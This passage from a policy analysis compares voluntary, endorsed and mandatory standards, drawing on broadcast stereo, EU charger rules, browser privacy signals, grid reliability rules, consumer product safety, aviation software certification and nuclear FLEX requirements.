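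The arrangement combined an endorsement with a small mandate. Stations could choose another system, but any that used the tone had to follow the whole standard. *Stereo/Multichannel Audio in Production and Broadcasting* (1985) says the FCC "backed into an endorsement". The FCC left almost everything else to the market. It even dropped its own proposal for a minimum separation between the left and right channels, arguing that stations had good reason to offer decent sound.

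By November 1986 more than 150 television stations were using BTSC and two major networks were supplying programmes in stereo, according to *The BTSC Multi-Channel Television Sound System* (1986). *Implementing the BTSC Companding System for Multichannel TV Sound* credits the general adoption of BTSC to both the protected tone and the industry's strong consensus.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

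| | FM stereo | Television stereo | AM stereo |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC's decision | One system for any station that broadcasts in stereo | Any system, with BTSC's pilot tone protected | Any system until 1993 |
| Had the industry agreed on a system? | No, but it ran joint tests | Yes | No |
| Early adoption | Nearly a quarter of stations after about three years | More than 150 stations after two and a half years | About 11% of stations after nearly six years |

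Adoption was fastest with a mandate and slowest when the FCC left the choice alone, but the gap between television and AM is smaller than it may look. The United States had a little over 1,200 television stations in 1986, so BTSC had reached about an eighth of them. AM stereo took more than twice as long to reach a similar share.

It's also hard to say how much the protected tone contributed to that difference. The FCC protected BTSC because the industry had already united behind it, and an agreed system might well have spread without protection. Before the FCC acted, the December 1983 vote had already given television stations reason to expect that others would adopt BTSC, whereas AM stations had to guess which of five systems the others would buy.

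FM stereo is a better comparison with AM stereo on this point, because the industry had not settled on one system in either case. The FCC chose an FM system in 1961 without an industry agreement and the technology spread, which suggests that a regulator can break a deadlock. But the FCC also tried to break the AM deadlock by choosing Magnavox's system in 1980, and failed. It could explain its 1961 decision with field tests that the competitors had helped to run, but its own staff could not defend the 1980 choice. A workable mandate for AM stereo may not have been available in 1982.

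Demand also differed between AM and FM stereo. Huff reports that AM stations had 70% of American radio listeners in 1973, but by 1985 FM stations had 70%. Many AM stations had responded by switching to news and talk, which gain little from stereo. FM stereo gave music listeners a better version of something they already liked. Braun criticizes how the FCC handled AM stereo, but accepts that the technology might have made little impression even with an official standard.

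The later figures support him. If fear of choosing the wrong system had been the main obstacle, stations should have moved quickly once C-Quam had clearly won. Between early 1988 and the FCC's proposal five years later, the number of C-Quam receivers sold doubled from 12 million to 24 million, yet the number of C-Quam stations rose only from 442 to 591, or about 30 a year. Because of the FCC's 1982 decision, AM stereo probably lost some years in which it might have found an audience, but the decision is unlikely to be the main reason the technology failed.

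A mandate also doesn't ensure that anyone buys the product. In 1950 the FCC adopted CBS's colour television system, which existing sets could not receive without a converter. Owners resisted paying for one (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992, *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television*). Three years later the FCC replaced the CBS system with one that worked with existing sets.

### When a mandatory standard is justified

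*Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry* (Besen and Johnson, 1986) examines AM stereo and other broadcasting cases. It concludes that a formal standard may be especially important when users don't know what other users prefer and no technology is the clear favourite. Both conditions held for AM stereo in 1982. The conclusion covers standards set by private bodies as well as by governments, so it doesn't support a mandate in particular. The television industry, for example, met the same need with a committee.

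Besen and Johnson also warned that governments should avoid compulsory standards while the competing technologies are changing rapidly, and that the case for compulsion is weakest when people use a technology in widely varying ways. But waiting for the technologies to settle leaves users without a compulsory standard in the early years, when they know least about what others will choose. BTSC's protected tone was one way around this problem, because it gave buyers some security but left a better system free to enter.

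Digital television raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Japan chose a high-definition system early and was broadcasting it eight hours a day by late 1991, while the FCC let several developers compete and did not expect to choose before late 1993. Farrell and Shapiro thought that Japan might have won a "Pyrrhic victory", since its analogue system would probably be worse than an all-digital American one. In its notice *Advanced Television Systems* (1995), the FCC reconsidered whether broadcasters had to use their new channels mainly for high definition. In December 1996 it made most of the industry's digital standard compulsory but left out a table of 18 permitted picture formats. Computer companies had objected to the table, partly because it included formats that draw only every other line of the picture on each pass, and a month earlier broadcasters and television manufacturers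 had agreed with them to drop it. Some networks went on to broadcast high definition in 720 lines and others in 1,080, and manufacturers built sets that could show both. The FCC had therefore mandated the signal that every station and set had to share, and left the choice of picture format, where receivers could handle the differences, to the market.

### The European phone charger

The European Union first endorsed a common phone charger and later mandated one. In June 2009 ten companies, including Apple, Nokia and Samsung, signed a memorandum of understanding promising that new phones able to exchange data with a computer would work with a common charger based on the micro-USB connector. The European Commission had pressed the industry for an agreement and publicly backed the result. Four more companies joined later.

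Most of the market adopted the standard. By the Commission's count, the number of charger types fell from about 30 to three within a few years. Phone makers had little to gain from a connector of their own, and customers liked being able to borrow a charger.

Apple, however, kept its own connector, because the memorandum let companies comply by offering an adaptor. In 2012 it replaced that connector with another of its own, Lightning. Apple earned licence fees from companies that made Lightning accessories, and customers who owned those accessories had a reason to buy another iPhone. In Besen and Saloner's scheme, Apple resembled Ashton-Tate, a software company that did not want its own language to become a common standard.

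The memorandum expired in 2012, and the companies extended it by letter until 2014. In 2018 several of them, including Apple, proposed a successor based on the newer USB-C connector. It would still have let a manufacturer keep its own socket on the phone, as long as the other end of the cable fitted a standard charger. The Commission judged that inadequate. By the Commission's figures for 2018, nine years after the memorandum, half of the chargers sold with phones in the EU had a micro-USB connector and 29% had USB-C, as manufacturers moved from one to the other. The remaining 21% had Lightning, which was outside the common system.

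The Commission proposed legislation in 2021. Its impact assessment found that the average consumer owned about three phone chargers and regularly used two, and that 38% of consumers had at some point been unable to charge a phone because the available chargers did not fit. People were spending about €2.4 billion a year on chargers bought separately, and discarded and unused chargers made up about 11,000 tonnes of waste a year. The Commission expected its proposal to save consumers €250 million a year and cut waste by almost 1,000 tonnes, only about a tenth of each total. Some of the benefit would come from a separate rule letting customers buy a device without a charger.

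Directive 2022/2380 made USB-C compulsory for phones, tablets, cameras and several other types of device from 28 December 2024, and for laptops from April 2026. Apple, which had argued that a compulsory connector would discourage innovation, put USB-C on the iPhone in September 2023. It had already moved its laptops and some of its tablets to USB-C, so the iPhone might eventually have switched anyway, but the law very probably made the switch happen sooner.

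Apple's argument about innovation is similar to Besen and Johnson's warning about changing technology. The directive addresses this concern by letting the Commission update the required connector without a new law. That helps only if the Commission recognises a better connector. Manufacturers also have less reason to develop one if they cannot sell it in Europe until the requirement is updated.

### Browser privacy signals

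A shared format can also carry a request that costs money to obey. Do Not Track was a browser setting that added one short line to each web page request, saying that the user did not want to be tracked. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and by the end of 2012 all the main browsers could send the signal. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, supported the idea in 2010. In February 2012 an alliance of online advertisers promised to honour the signal, and the White House welcomed the promise.

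Do Not Track looked like a compatibility standard and had the incentives of a safety standard. Websites could read the signal easily, but a site that obeyed it would lose some of its income from targeted advertising while its competitors kept tracking users.

The advertisers' promise soon ran into this problem. Microsoft announced that its next browser would switch the signal on by default, which would have greatly increased the number of people sites could not track. The advertisers replied that their members did not have to honour signals that a browser sent by default. Meanwhile, a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, the private body that writes many web standards, argued for years about what a site should have to do when it received the signal. The group closed in 2019 after concluding that too few companies supported the standard to justify further work. A California law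 of 2013 had required sites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, and many disclosed that they did not respond to it.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy advocates launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser again adds a short line to each request, this time telling the site not to sell or share the user's data. The main change was that regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, in force from August 2020, require covered businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request to opt out of the sale of personal information.

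California's attorney general enforced the duty against Sephora, a cosmetics retailer. He alleged that the company had sold customers' data without telling them, ignored opt-out requests sent through Global Privacy Control, and failed to fix these violations within the 30 days the law then allowed. In August 2022 Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million and to honour the signal. Under Do Not Track, a site could ignore the signal without penalty unless it had promised to obey it.

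The two signals differed in more than legal duty. Nobody had settled what "tracking" meant for the first, while California's law defined the sale of data, so the second gave sites a more precise instruction. A single settlement also can't show how many sites now comply. Still, browsers could send a common signal in both cases, and sites risked a penalty for ignoring it only in the second.

The burden of that duty depends on how many people send the signal, and several of the most widely used browsers have not offered a built-in setting for it. A California law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to include one starting in January 2027.

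## What changed when voluntary safety standards became compulsory?

The two browser privacy signals give only a rough idea of what legal force adds. Three American cases give a better one, because largely the same safety rules were voluntary for years before they became binding. The rules covered trees near power lines, power plants in cold weather and products for small children. In each case, a disaster or a series of product recalls helped prompt the change in the law and probably also changed firms' behaviour directly.

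### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Trees near power lines in Ohio were part of the initial cause. A heavily loaded transmission line heats up and sags, and if it comes too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and protective equipment shuts the line off. The load then moves to other lines, which heat up and sag in turn.

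The industry already had rules for running the grid safely, but the private body that wrote them, the North American Electric Reliability Council, had no power to punish a utility that broke them. CBS News reported in 2004 that the Ohio power company and others had "largely ignored" many of these rules. A joint inquiry by the American and Canadian governments, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, called first for mandatory rules with substantial penalties in its final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004). The Task Force also found that the causes of earlier large outages were "strikingly similar", so utilities had had several warnings while the rules were voluntary.

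### Who writes, approves and enforces the rules

In August 2005, Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, to certify one organisation to write reliability standards. In 2006 FERC chose the industry's existing body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

A NERC team drafts each standard, and NERC submits it to FERC. FERC approves the standard if it finds it reasonable, fair and in the public interest, and every company within the standard's scope must then comply. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to change one, but it doesn't write the text itself. Regional bodies under NERC investigate violations and propose fines. FERC can review a fine or let it stand, and it can also enforce the standards itself. NERC is thus a self-regulatory organisation under a public regulator, as is the organisation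 that American brokers must join.

The Federal Register's *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013) shows how much FERC does before it approves a standard. NERC had used the Gallet equation to calculate how far trees must stay from a power line. FERC hired a national laboratory to check the mathematics, sent NERC a list of questions, and invited public comments, receiving 20 sets. It then approved the standard but ordered NERC to test the distances in practice. It also told NERC to raise the risk rating of one requirement from medium to high, because problems on the lines it covered had previously started wider failures.

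FERC approved the first group of standards, including one on trees, in March 2007, accepting 83 of the 107 that NERC had proposed, according to FERC's *Supporting Statement for RM12-4 Final Rule* (2013).

### Trees and power lines

This standard, FAC-003-1, required transmission line owners to write and carry out a plan for managing trees. Owners had to keep a minimum distance between the line and any vegetation at all times, and a larger distance, mostly of their own choosing, whenever they trimmed. NERC had adopted the same text as a voluntary standard in 2006. It became binding on 18 June 2007, as ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained* notes.

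NERC's *Vegetation-Related Transmission Outage Report Third Quarter 2009* (2009) counts "grow-ins", outages caused by a tree growing into a line. Lines of 230,000 volts and above had 7 in 2004, 15 in 2005, 9 in 2006, 15 in 2007, 11 in 2008 and 3 in the first nine months of 2009. Most grow-ins happen between July and September, at the end of the growing season, so most of a normal year's total should have appeared by the end of September.

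The mandate took time to work. There were 11 grow-ins in July to September 2007, the first full quarter under the binding standard. Clearing thousands of miles of line takes time, and some utilities may have reported outages more fully once the law required it. The number then fell quickly. Outages caused by trees falling onto lines offer a rough comparison. The third-quarter counts come from the 2009 report and NERC's *Third Quarter 2008 Vegetation-Related Transmission Outages* (2008).

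| July to September | Trees that grew into lines | Trees that fell onto lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 11 | 3 |
| 2008 | 5 | 6 |
| 2009 | 0 | 3 |

Every grow-in outage violated the standard, but a fall did not if the tree had stood outside the strip of land that the utility controls. All the falls in the 2008 and 2009 quarters involved trees outside the strip. In one, a thunderstorm blew down a 95-foot poplar 30 feet outside it. Only the outages that broke the rule declined, so calm weather is unlikely to explain the decline. The numbers are small, though, and a utility can prevent a grow-in much more easily than it can stop a neighbour's tree from falling in a storm.

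The improvement was not permanent either. From July 2009 to June 2010, utilities reported no trees growing into lines and none falling onto them from the utilities' own land. Then, within a short time, trees grew into three lines in three regions, in two cases from directly under the line. NERC's *On the Need for Rigorous Vegetation Management* (2010) told owners to review their work and warned them not to rely on what inspectors could see from the air. Still, by 2013 FERC thought the industry had made "important strides" in preventing tree contacts.

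### What the fines add

Known fines vary widely. *NERC Case Notes*, a summary of enforcement cases by the law firm White & Case, records a single $5,000 penalty against Allegheny Power for several violations. The regional body had concluded that the violation of the tree standard posed no serious risk, and FERC let the penalty stand in April 2010. Cases can also take more than a year. American Electric Power had a grow-in on a 345,000-volt line in Louisiana in August 2010, and the penalty case is dated March 2012.

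A utility deciding how much to trim the trees near its lines would have had the risk of a large penalty in mind. The 2005 law allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and regulators showed that they would impose large ones. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before, though trees had not caused it. Fines of $5,000 can't explain why utilities cleared their lines, because a fine of that size probably costs less than a few days' work by a tree crew.

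Detection mattered at least as much. Grid operators notice immediately when a major transmission line shuts off, and NERC expected owners to report within 48 hours if they suspected a tree had grown into the line. The chance of detection, *p* in the earlier worked example, was therefore close to one for any tree that caused a lasting outage.

Public attention is the main rival explanation, but it doesn't fit the dates well. NERC's board adopted a programme of improvements in February 2004, and FERC sent Congress a report on tree management that September, according to the chronology on FERC's *Power Blackout* page. Grow-ins then doubled in 2005. A lasting decline came only in the two years with penalties, after three years of official attention without them. This is fairly strong evidence that the 2007 change as a whole reduced grow-ins, but weaker evidence that legal force did so on its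 own, because the change also brought auditors, published violations and a regular process for handling them.

The standard's content stayed the same until 2013, when FERC approved a stricter version. An owner now broke the rule whenever a tree came within the minimum distance of a line, even if nothing went wrong. The new version required yearly inspections, whereas owners had previously set their own schedules. It also required owners to finish all the work in their annual plans, and it covered some lower-voltage lines whose failure could spread.

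Most lines below 200,000 volts remained outside the rule. LiveEO, which sells satellite monitoring of vegetation and would gain from a broader rule, writes that NERC has recommended covering lines down to 100,000 volts. It also writes that lines between 100,000 and 199,000 volts account for 86% of vegetation-contact outages. There are many more of these lines than higher-voltage ones, often in narrower corridors, so the 86% figure does not show how many outages the existing rule prevents.

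### Power plants in winter

NERC and FERC already had their new powers in February 2011, when a cold front in the south-west knocked out so many power plants that grid operators had to cut off customers. FERC and NERC investigated, and that August they recommended ways for owners to protect their plants from freezing. NERC could have written these recommendations into a binding standard, but they were voluntary, as Utility Dive reported.

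Ten years later a much larger freeze hit Texas and its neighbours. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, the joint inquiry with FERC, found that 1,045 generating units had failed, reduced their output or been unable to start. Unplanned outages reached 65,622 megawatts, compared with 14,702 in 2011. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 people died, most from outage-related causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The Texas grid came close to complete collapse. At one point operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 more megawatts of generation from disconnecting automatically.

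Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. The owners of the plants that froze bore very little of this. They lose sales when a plant stops, but may reasonably doubt that protecting it against a storm that comes once or twice a decade will pay for itself. Winter protection is therefore like a safety standard in that owners pay for measures that mostly benefit others. The inquiry recommended giving owners a chance to recover what they spend on this protection.

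Most owners had followed the 2011 recommendations at least as far as writing a winter plan, although FERC's chairman, Richard Glick, said in its announcement of the preliminary findings that the recommendations "were not acted on". The inquiry found 78 units with no winter plan: 49 in the region north of Texas that the Southwest Power Pool runs (15% of the units there), 26 in Texas (7%) and 3 in the southern part of the neighbouring Midcontinent system (4%).

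The winter plans often failed. In 81% of the outages that freezing caused, the unit stopped at a temperature above the one its owner said it could withstand. These units had a total capacity of about 63,000 megawatts, roughly ten times the 6,500 megawatts of the units without a plan. The larger part of the problem was therefore plants whose owners had taken some steps to prepare for winter but could not run them in conditions they claimed to be ready for.

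### The binding winter standards

The first mandatory rule mostly addressed the smaller part of the problem, the units without cold-weather plans. NERC had started drafting it before the 2021 storm, and FERC approved it that August. According to S&P Global (2021), it requires each generator to have a cold-weather plan that covers freeze protection, fuel and the temperatures at which the plant can operate. The rule forces the 78 units without plans to write them, but it may change little at a plant whose existing plan doesn't work.

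In November 2021, the inquiry recommended much more, including that owners identify and protect the parts that could freeze and refit existing plants to run at a set temperature based on past extremes, allowing for wind and rain. After a freeze-related failure, owners would have to produce a plan to correct the cause. NERC put much of this into a second standard, EOP-012. FERC approved the first version in February 2023, and a revised version took effect in October 2024.

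Neither standard applies to the gas industry. Fuel problems caused 31.4% of the outages, reductions and failed starts in 2021, and most of those were problems with natural gas supply. Wells froze or lost electricity, and gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. NERC has no authority over gas wells, so the inquiry could only recommend that Congress, state legislatures and other regulators require well owners to prepare for cold weather.

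The first rule took effect in April 2023, giving owners more than a year and a half after its approval to comply. Before then, in December 2022, a severe storm struck, and the FERC and NERC inquiry counted about 90,500 megawatts of unplanned outages across the eastern half of the country. Utilities in the south-east had to cut off customers. Texas utilities did not have to. The state had passed its own law in 2021 requiring plants to prepare for winter, and enforced it with inspections and large fines. That is encouraging for binding rules, but the 2022 storm was also less severe in Texas than the 2021 storm.

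NERC reported that operators did not have to cut off customers during two significant winter storms in 2024. *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) says that generators performed better in the cold following efforts by NERC and FERC, though major winter storms still pose a significant risk. According to T&D World, a trade magazine, NERC credits better planning and emergency response as well as weatherisation.

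NERC is judging its own work, and two storms in one year are a small sample. The storms came in January, before EOP-012 took effect, so that standard could have helped only by encouraging owners to prepare early. Owners had also just seen the damage an unprepared winter can do, and Texas had acted separately. Legal force probably contributed to the improvement, but the evidence is weaker than for trees, where the rule's wording stayed the same and the decline came only after it became binding.

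### When the product regulator must rely on a voluntary standard

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of types of household product, and American law discourages it from issuing mandatory standards. Congress created the agency in 1972 with broad power to write such standards, as an alternative to industry self-regulation. In 1981, Congress instead required the agency to rely on any voluntary standard that would adequately reduce the risk and was likely to have substantial compliance.

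The agency's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) describe how it applies this reliance test. Its engineers, economists, doctors and other staff compare the standard's requirements with the known injuries, much as they would for a proposed mandatory rule. If the standard falls short in only a few areas, the agency may postpone its own rule and ask the private body to fix them. When the agency starts to write a rule, it invites anyone to submit an existing standard or promise a new one, so an industry can still avoid a mandate after the process has begun.

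To decide whether substantial compliance is likely, a regulator must forecast what firms will do, and the law doesn't specify what percentage counts as "substantial". A regulator could base the forecast on past compliance if it had the data, but GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012) found that the CPSC did not routinely track compliance with voluntary standards and had run no formal programme to test for it since 2002. Agency officials blamed limited resources and other priorities. About 25 staff were following the development of 68 standards, which they said was the most they could handle.

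GAO had to ask people in the field instead. Industry representatives and consumer groups generally thought compliance was high, and some said it reached 90% for certain standards, but these groups didn't track it either. Product-safety experts expected lower compliance for cheap goods, goods sold mainly online, and products with many manufacturers or mostly foreign ones. These opinions are plausible, but the 90% figure is an estimate by people with a stake in the system.

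Manufacturers face pressure to comply with a safety standard even when it is voluntary. Some shops refuse to stock products that lack a certification mark, and some trade associations test their members' goods. A manufacturer that ignores a voluntary standard also weakens its defence in a lawsuit, and the CPSC can treat non-compliance as evidence of a serious hazard and seek a recall. These pressures are much weaker for a small foreign company that sells directly to customers, has no brand to protect and is hard to sue.

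In 2001 the American association of cigarette lighter manufacturers asked the CPSC to make the voluntary lighter standard compulsory because so many imported lighters, especially from China, did not meet it. Companies that already met the standard had little to lose from a mandate and would no longer have to compete with cheaper lighters that did not. Eleven years later the agency had issued no general rule on how lighters must be built, though it had required child-resistant mechanisms on disposable ones since 1994. A legal expert told GAO that a mandatory lighter rule had taken ten years to issue after the decision to act. The agency had also been considering a rule on fires in upholstered furniture since 1972.

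A 2008 law gave the CPSC a quicker way to act against products that don't meet a voluntary standard. If the standard has reduced injuries and most of the industry follows it, the agency can declare that any product lacking a particular safety feature is a substantial hazard. Customs officers must then refuse the product entry. By 2012 the CPSC had done this twice, for children's coats with drawstrings that could strangle them and for hair dryers without protection against electric shock in water. Two legal experts told GAO that this in effect makes a voluntary standard mandatory without the usual procedure. The approach works only for defects an inspector can readily see, which rules out hazards such as lead in paint.

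### Infant products after 2008

After a surge of recalls in 2007 and 2008, many of them of toys, Congress used the same law, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, to order the CPSC to make the voluntary standards for toys and for durable infant and toddler products mandatory. This removed the reliance test for cribs, pushchairs, baby walkers and similar goods.

When the standards became compulsory, independent laboratories also had to test children's products before sale. Previously, manufacturers could choose whether to join their association's testing scheme. The agency gained stronger enforcement powers and moved staff from voluntary standards to the new rules for infant products. The number of voluntary standards and codes it supported fell from 74 in 2008 to 39 in 2009, then recovered to about 60.

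Baby walker injuries are unusually well documented. The main danger is a baby rolling the walker down stairs. From 1997, the voluntary standard required walkers either to be too wide for an ordinary doorway or to stop at the edge of a step. The CPSC made a stricter version mandatory in 2010. In *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States*, Sims and colleagues (2018) used records from a national sample of hospital emergency departments to estimate that injuries fell from 20,650 in 1990 to 3,201 in 2003, a drop of 84.5%. Average yearly injuries were 22.7% lower in the four years after the mandatory standard than in the four years before it.

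By far the larger fall therefore came while the standard was voluntary, which is good evidence that a safety standard can succeed without legal force. The change in design was cheap, solved most of the problem and gave manufacturers some protection in court. But the standard was not the only cause. Many parents switched to stationary play centres in the 1990s, and older walkers gradually wore out. The CPSC had also begun work on a possible mandatory rule in 1994, so manufacturers were under some pressure.

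The later fall of 22.7% is better read as an upper limit on the effect of making the standard compulsory, because the mandatory version also included tougher tests and required laboratories to check the products, and injuries might have continued to decline anyway. ANSI and ULSE's *Principles for Measuring the Impact of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2023) also notes that hospital records omit people treated by family doctors and urgent-care clinics. The standards body ULSE had this problem when it tried to measure the effect of its own standard for garage-door openers. If more parents took children with minor injuries to clinics instead of hospitals, the records would show a decline even if just as many children were hurt.

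Making crib safety standards compulsory extended them to cribs already in use, whereas the voluntary standard applied only to new products. Many older cribs had a side that slid down, and the CPSC linked these drop-sides to at least 32 infant deaths between 2000 and 2010. By then the agency had recalled millions of them, and ASTM had revised its voluntary standard in 2009 to rule out the design, so manufacturers were giving it up before the mandatory standard took effect in June 2011. But the mandate also banned the resale of old cribs and required hotels and child-care centres to replace theirs by the end of 2012. These owners had taken no part in writing the voluntary standard.

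Mandatory rules still depend on someone finding the products that break them. A February 2026 GAO report examined how the CPSC deals with lead and other toxic substances in children's products (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). Manufacturers and importers must have these products tested, but so many goods arrive at American ports that the agency struggles to ensure compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Report Calls for Stronger Oversight of Toxic Substances in Imported Children's Products*. The seller of a cheap imported toy may therefore run little risk by ignoring a mandatory standard, unlike a utility, which has almost no chance of hiding that it let a tree shut down a major power line.

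## How does an endorsed standard become compulsory in practice?

Although a compulsory standard can go unenforced, as with cheap imported toys, sometimes almost every firm in an industry follows a standard that the law leaves optional. The alternative may cost too much, or the firm may have promised its regulator to follow the standard. Sometimes a second legal duty leaves the firm no way to avoid it, or courts, insurers and customers press the firm to comply.

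### Aircraft software

American regulations limit how likely an airliner's systems are to fail, but they don't tell manufacturers how to write the software that flies it. If a failure would prevent safe flight and landing, regulators look for odds of about one in a billion per flight hour (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). Nobody can prove that by testing, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Regulators therefore rely largely on evidence of how carefully a company wrote and checked its software.

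The standard DO-178C sets out what that evidence should be. A joint committee of two private bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote it between 2005 and 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). It sorts software into five levels by the worst harm a fault could do, and sets more objectives for the more dangerous levels. In the previous edition, DO-178B, the number of objectives ranged from 66 for the most critical software to 28 for the least critical software that had any.

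The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) endorses the airborne software standard DO-178C but does not mandate it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the regulations. A company that chooses to use DO-178C must follow every part that applies to its software.

A company that uses a different method has to show that the method gives the same assurance. The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) sets out the steps. It covers the previous edition of the standard, but the FAA still lists it as active.

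The company should get the FAA's agreement before it starts using the method. For each objective it wants to replace, it has to describe the objective's purpose and explain how its own method achieves it, citing research, scientific evidence or established good practice. It also has to assess what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. Afterwards it must prove that it followed its plan, and account for any deviations and unsolved problems. The FAA warns that a late proposal may delay the project, and that other countries' regulators may reject a method it has accepted. The EU's regulator, for example, has to approve an alternative separately for each product, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). A manufacturer that wants to sell aircraft worldwide could therefore have to seek approval again in Europe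 for a method the FAA has already accepted.

DO-178B mostly doesn't say what its objectives are for, so describing their purpose can be hard. Rushby gives the example of a testing objective for the most critical software, which requires developers to show that each condition in a program's decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but because developers have to derive the tests from the written requirements, the objective also forces them to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that can never run. A company could propose an equally thorough way to test its code that doesn't serve the other two purposes. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the whole argument implied by DO-178C and found it difficult to tell why some of the evidence was supposed to support the conclusions.

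These burdens can lead a company to follow the standard even when its own method is cheaper to carry out and may be just as safe. Suppose that following the standard would cost a company 10, while its own method would cost 6 plus another 3 to prepare the case for it. The company would save 1 by using its own method. But if there is also a one-in-five chance that the regulator rejects the method late in the project, at a cost of 20, the method's expected cost rises from 9 to 13, and the company follows the standard.

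Nobody seems to have published a count of how many companies propose an alternative. Some have succeeded, since an FAA circular on DO-178C refers to applicants who had used other methods that the agency accepted. But *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes DO-178C as the primary means of getting civil aviation software approved, and complete replacements are probably rare. The FAA funded a search for alternatives from 2011 to 2014. In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (2016), Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues examined standards for medical devices, spacecraft and general software and found nothing that could replace DO-178B, but they found cheaper ways to meet its goals. Airbus, for example, had replaced some testing with mathematical proofs about its code, and DO-178C has a supplement that covers such proofs.

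Companies can also keep using the older edition, DO-178B. The FAA lets a developer use its established DO-178B processes on new software if those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at least as critical, and haven't changed significantly. Companies may avoid the current standard this way more often than by inventing a new method.

The pressure to follow DO-178C is greatest where it is hardest to prove that another method is adequate. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) reports that manufacturers of small aircraft and drones were working with regulators on other methods because DO-178C adds so much cost and time. It predicts that high-risk drone flights will need DO-178C anyway.

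The FAA has tried to make alternatives easier for everyone. In 2015 it brought together specialists to define the properties any approved product must have, whatever process produced it. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the three they settled on. The written description of what the product should do must match what its users and regulators need, the product must do what the description says, and anything extra in it must do no unacceptable harm. The group agreed on these in less than a year but found it harder to decide how to judge whether a product has them. Case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in both sets of criteria it had tried. A regulator can therefore welcome alternatives and still lack an easy way to assess them.

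### The EU presumption of conformity

The EU's presumption of conformity gives manufacturers a more definite benefit for following a standard. Since August 2025, most internet-connected wireless products, such as Wi-Fi speakers, have had to meet the Radio Equipment Directive's cybersecurity requirements.

If the speaker fully meets EN 18031, the standard the European Commission has referenced for these requirements, the company can do the assessment itself. It compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark the speaker needs for sale in the EU. The speaker is then presumed to meet the requirements, though national authorities can still test it and order it off the market if they can show what is wrong with it.

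If the company prefers its own security design, it has to explain in the technical file how the design meets the directive's requirements. It also has to pay a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such work, to examine the design or the company's quality system. The company then has to wait for the result and risks the examiner disagreeing. For a cheap speaker with a short shelf life, the wait alone could make the standard the only sensible choice.

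A company can also lose the presumption of conformity while fully following the standard. When the Commission referenced EN 18031 in January 2025, it attached restrictions. The standard allowed products whose users could choose not to set a password, and the Commission refused to presume that those products were secure. A speaker manufacturer relying on that option would need a notified body to assess its product, and had about six months to find one before the requirements took effect.

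The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016. The AI Act, like earlier EU product laws, presumes that a product following these standards meets the legal requirements they cover, and it applies this presumption to high-risk AI systems. Following the standards remains optional under both the AI Act and the earlier laws.

### Commitments to the nuclear regulator

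Once a nuclear plant adopts an endorsed guide, the choice may be hard to reverse, whereas a speaker maker can choose again with its next product.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A year later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every American plant to prepare for an extreme event that cut off its normal power and cooling water. Each plant had to be able to keep its reactor and spent fuel cool and protect the containment building, first with installed equipment, then with portable equipment kept on site, and finally with help from elsewhere.

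The order left the details to the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a guide called NEI 12-06. It recommended an approach called FLEX, in which plants would store portable pumps and generators where a flood or earthquake was unlikely to destroy them all. A site with two reactors would generally keep three sets, so that one could fail or be under repair. In August 2012 the NRC endorsed the guide, with some clarifications, as one acceptable way to meet the order.

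Plants had to file their plans by the end of February 2013, and they built them around NEI 12-06. NRC staff reviewed each plan against the guide and inspectors later checked the equipment, so a plant could no longer treat the guide as general advice. A plant that wanted to do something differently, such as keeping fewer spare hoses and cables, had to identify and justify the departure. A plant could have designed a complete alternative, but it would have had to persuade the NRC to accept it as the deadline for complying with the order approached.

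How firmly such a commitment binds a plant depends on where the plant or the NRC records it. A written promise to the NRC, which the agency calls a regulatory commitment, isn't legally enforceable by itself. The plant can change it, though it is expected to follow an agreed procedure and report significant changes to the NRC. If the plant describes the measure in its official safety analysis, it has to check any proposed change against a set of legal tests, and needs the NRC's permission if the change fails any of them. If the NRC makes the measure a condition of the licence, the plant needs a licence amendment to drop it, and breaking the condition is a violation.

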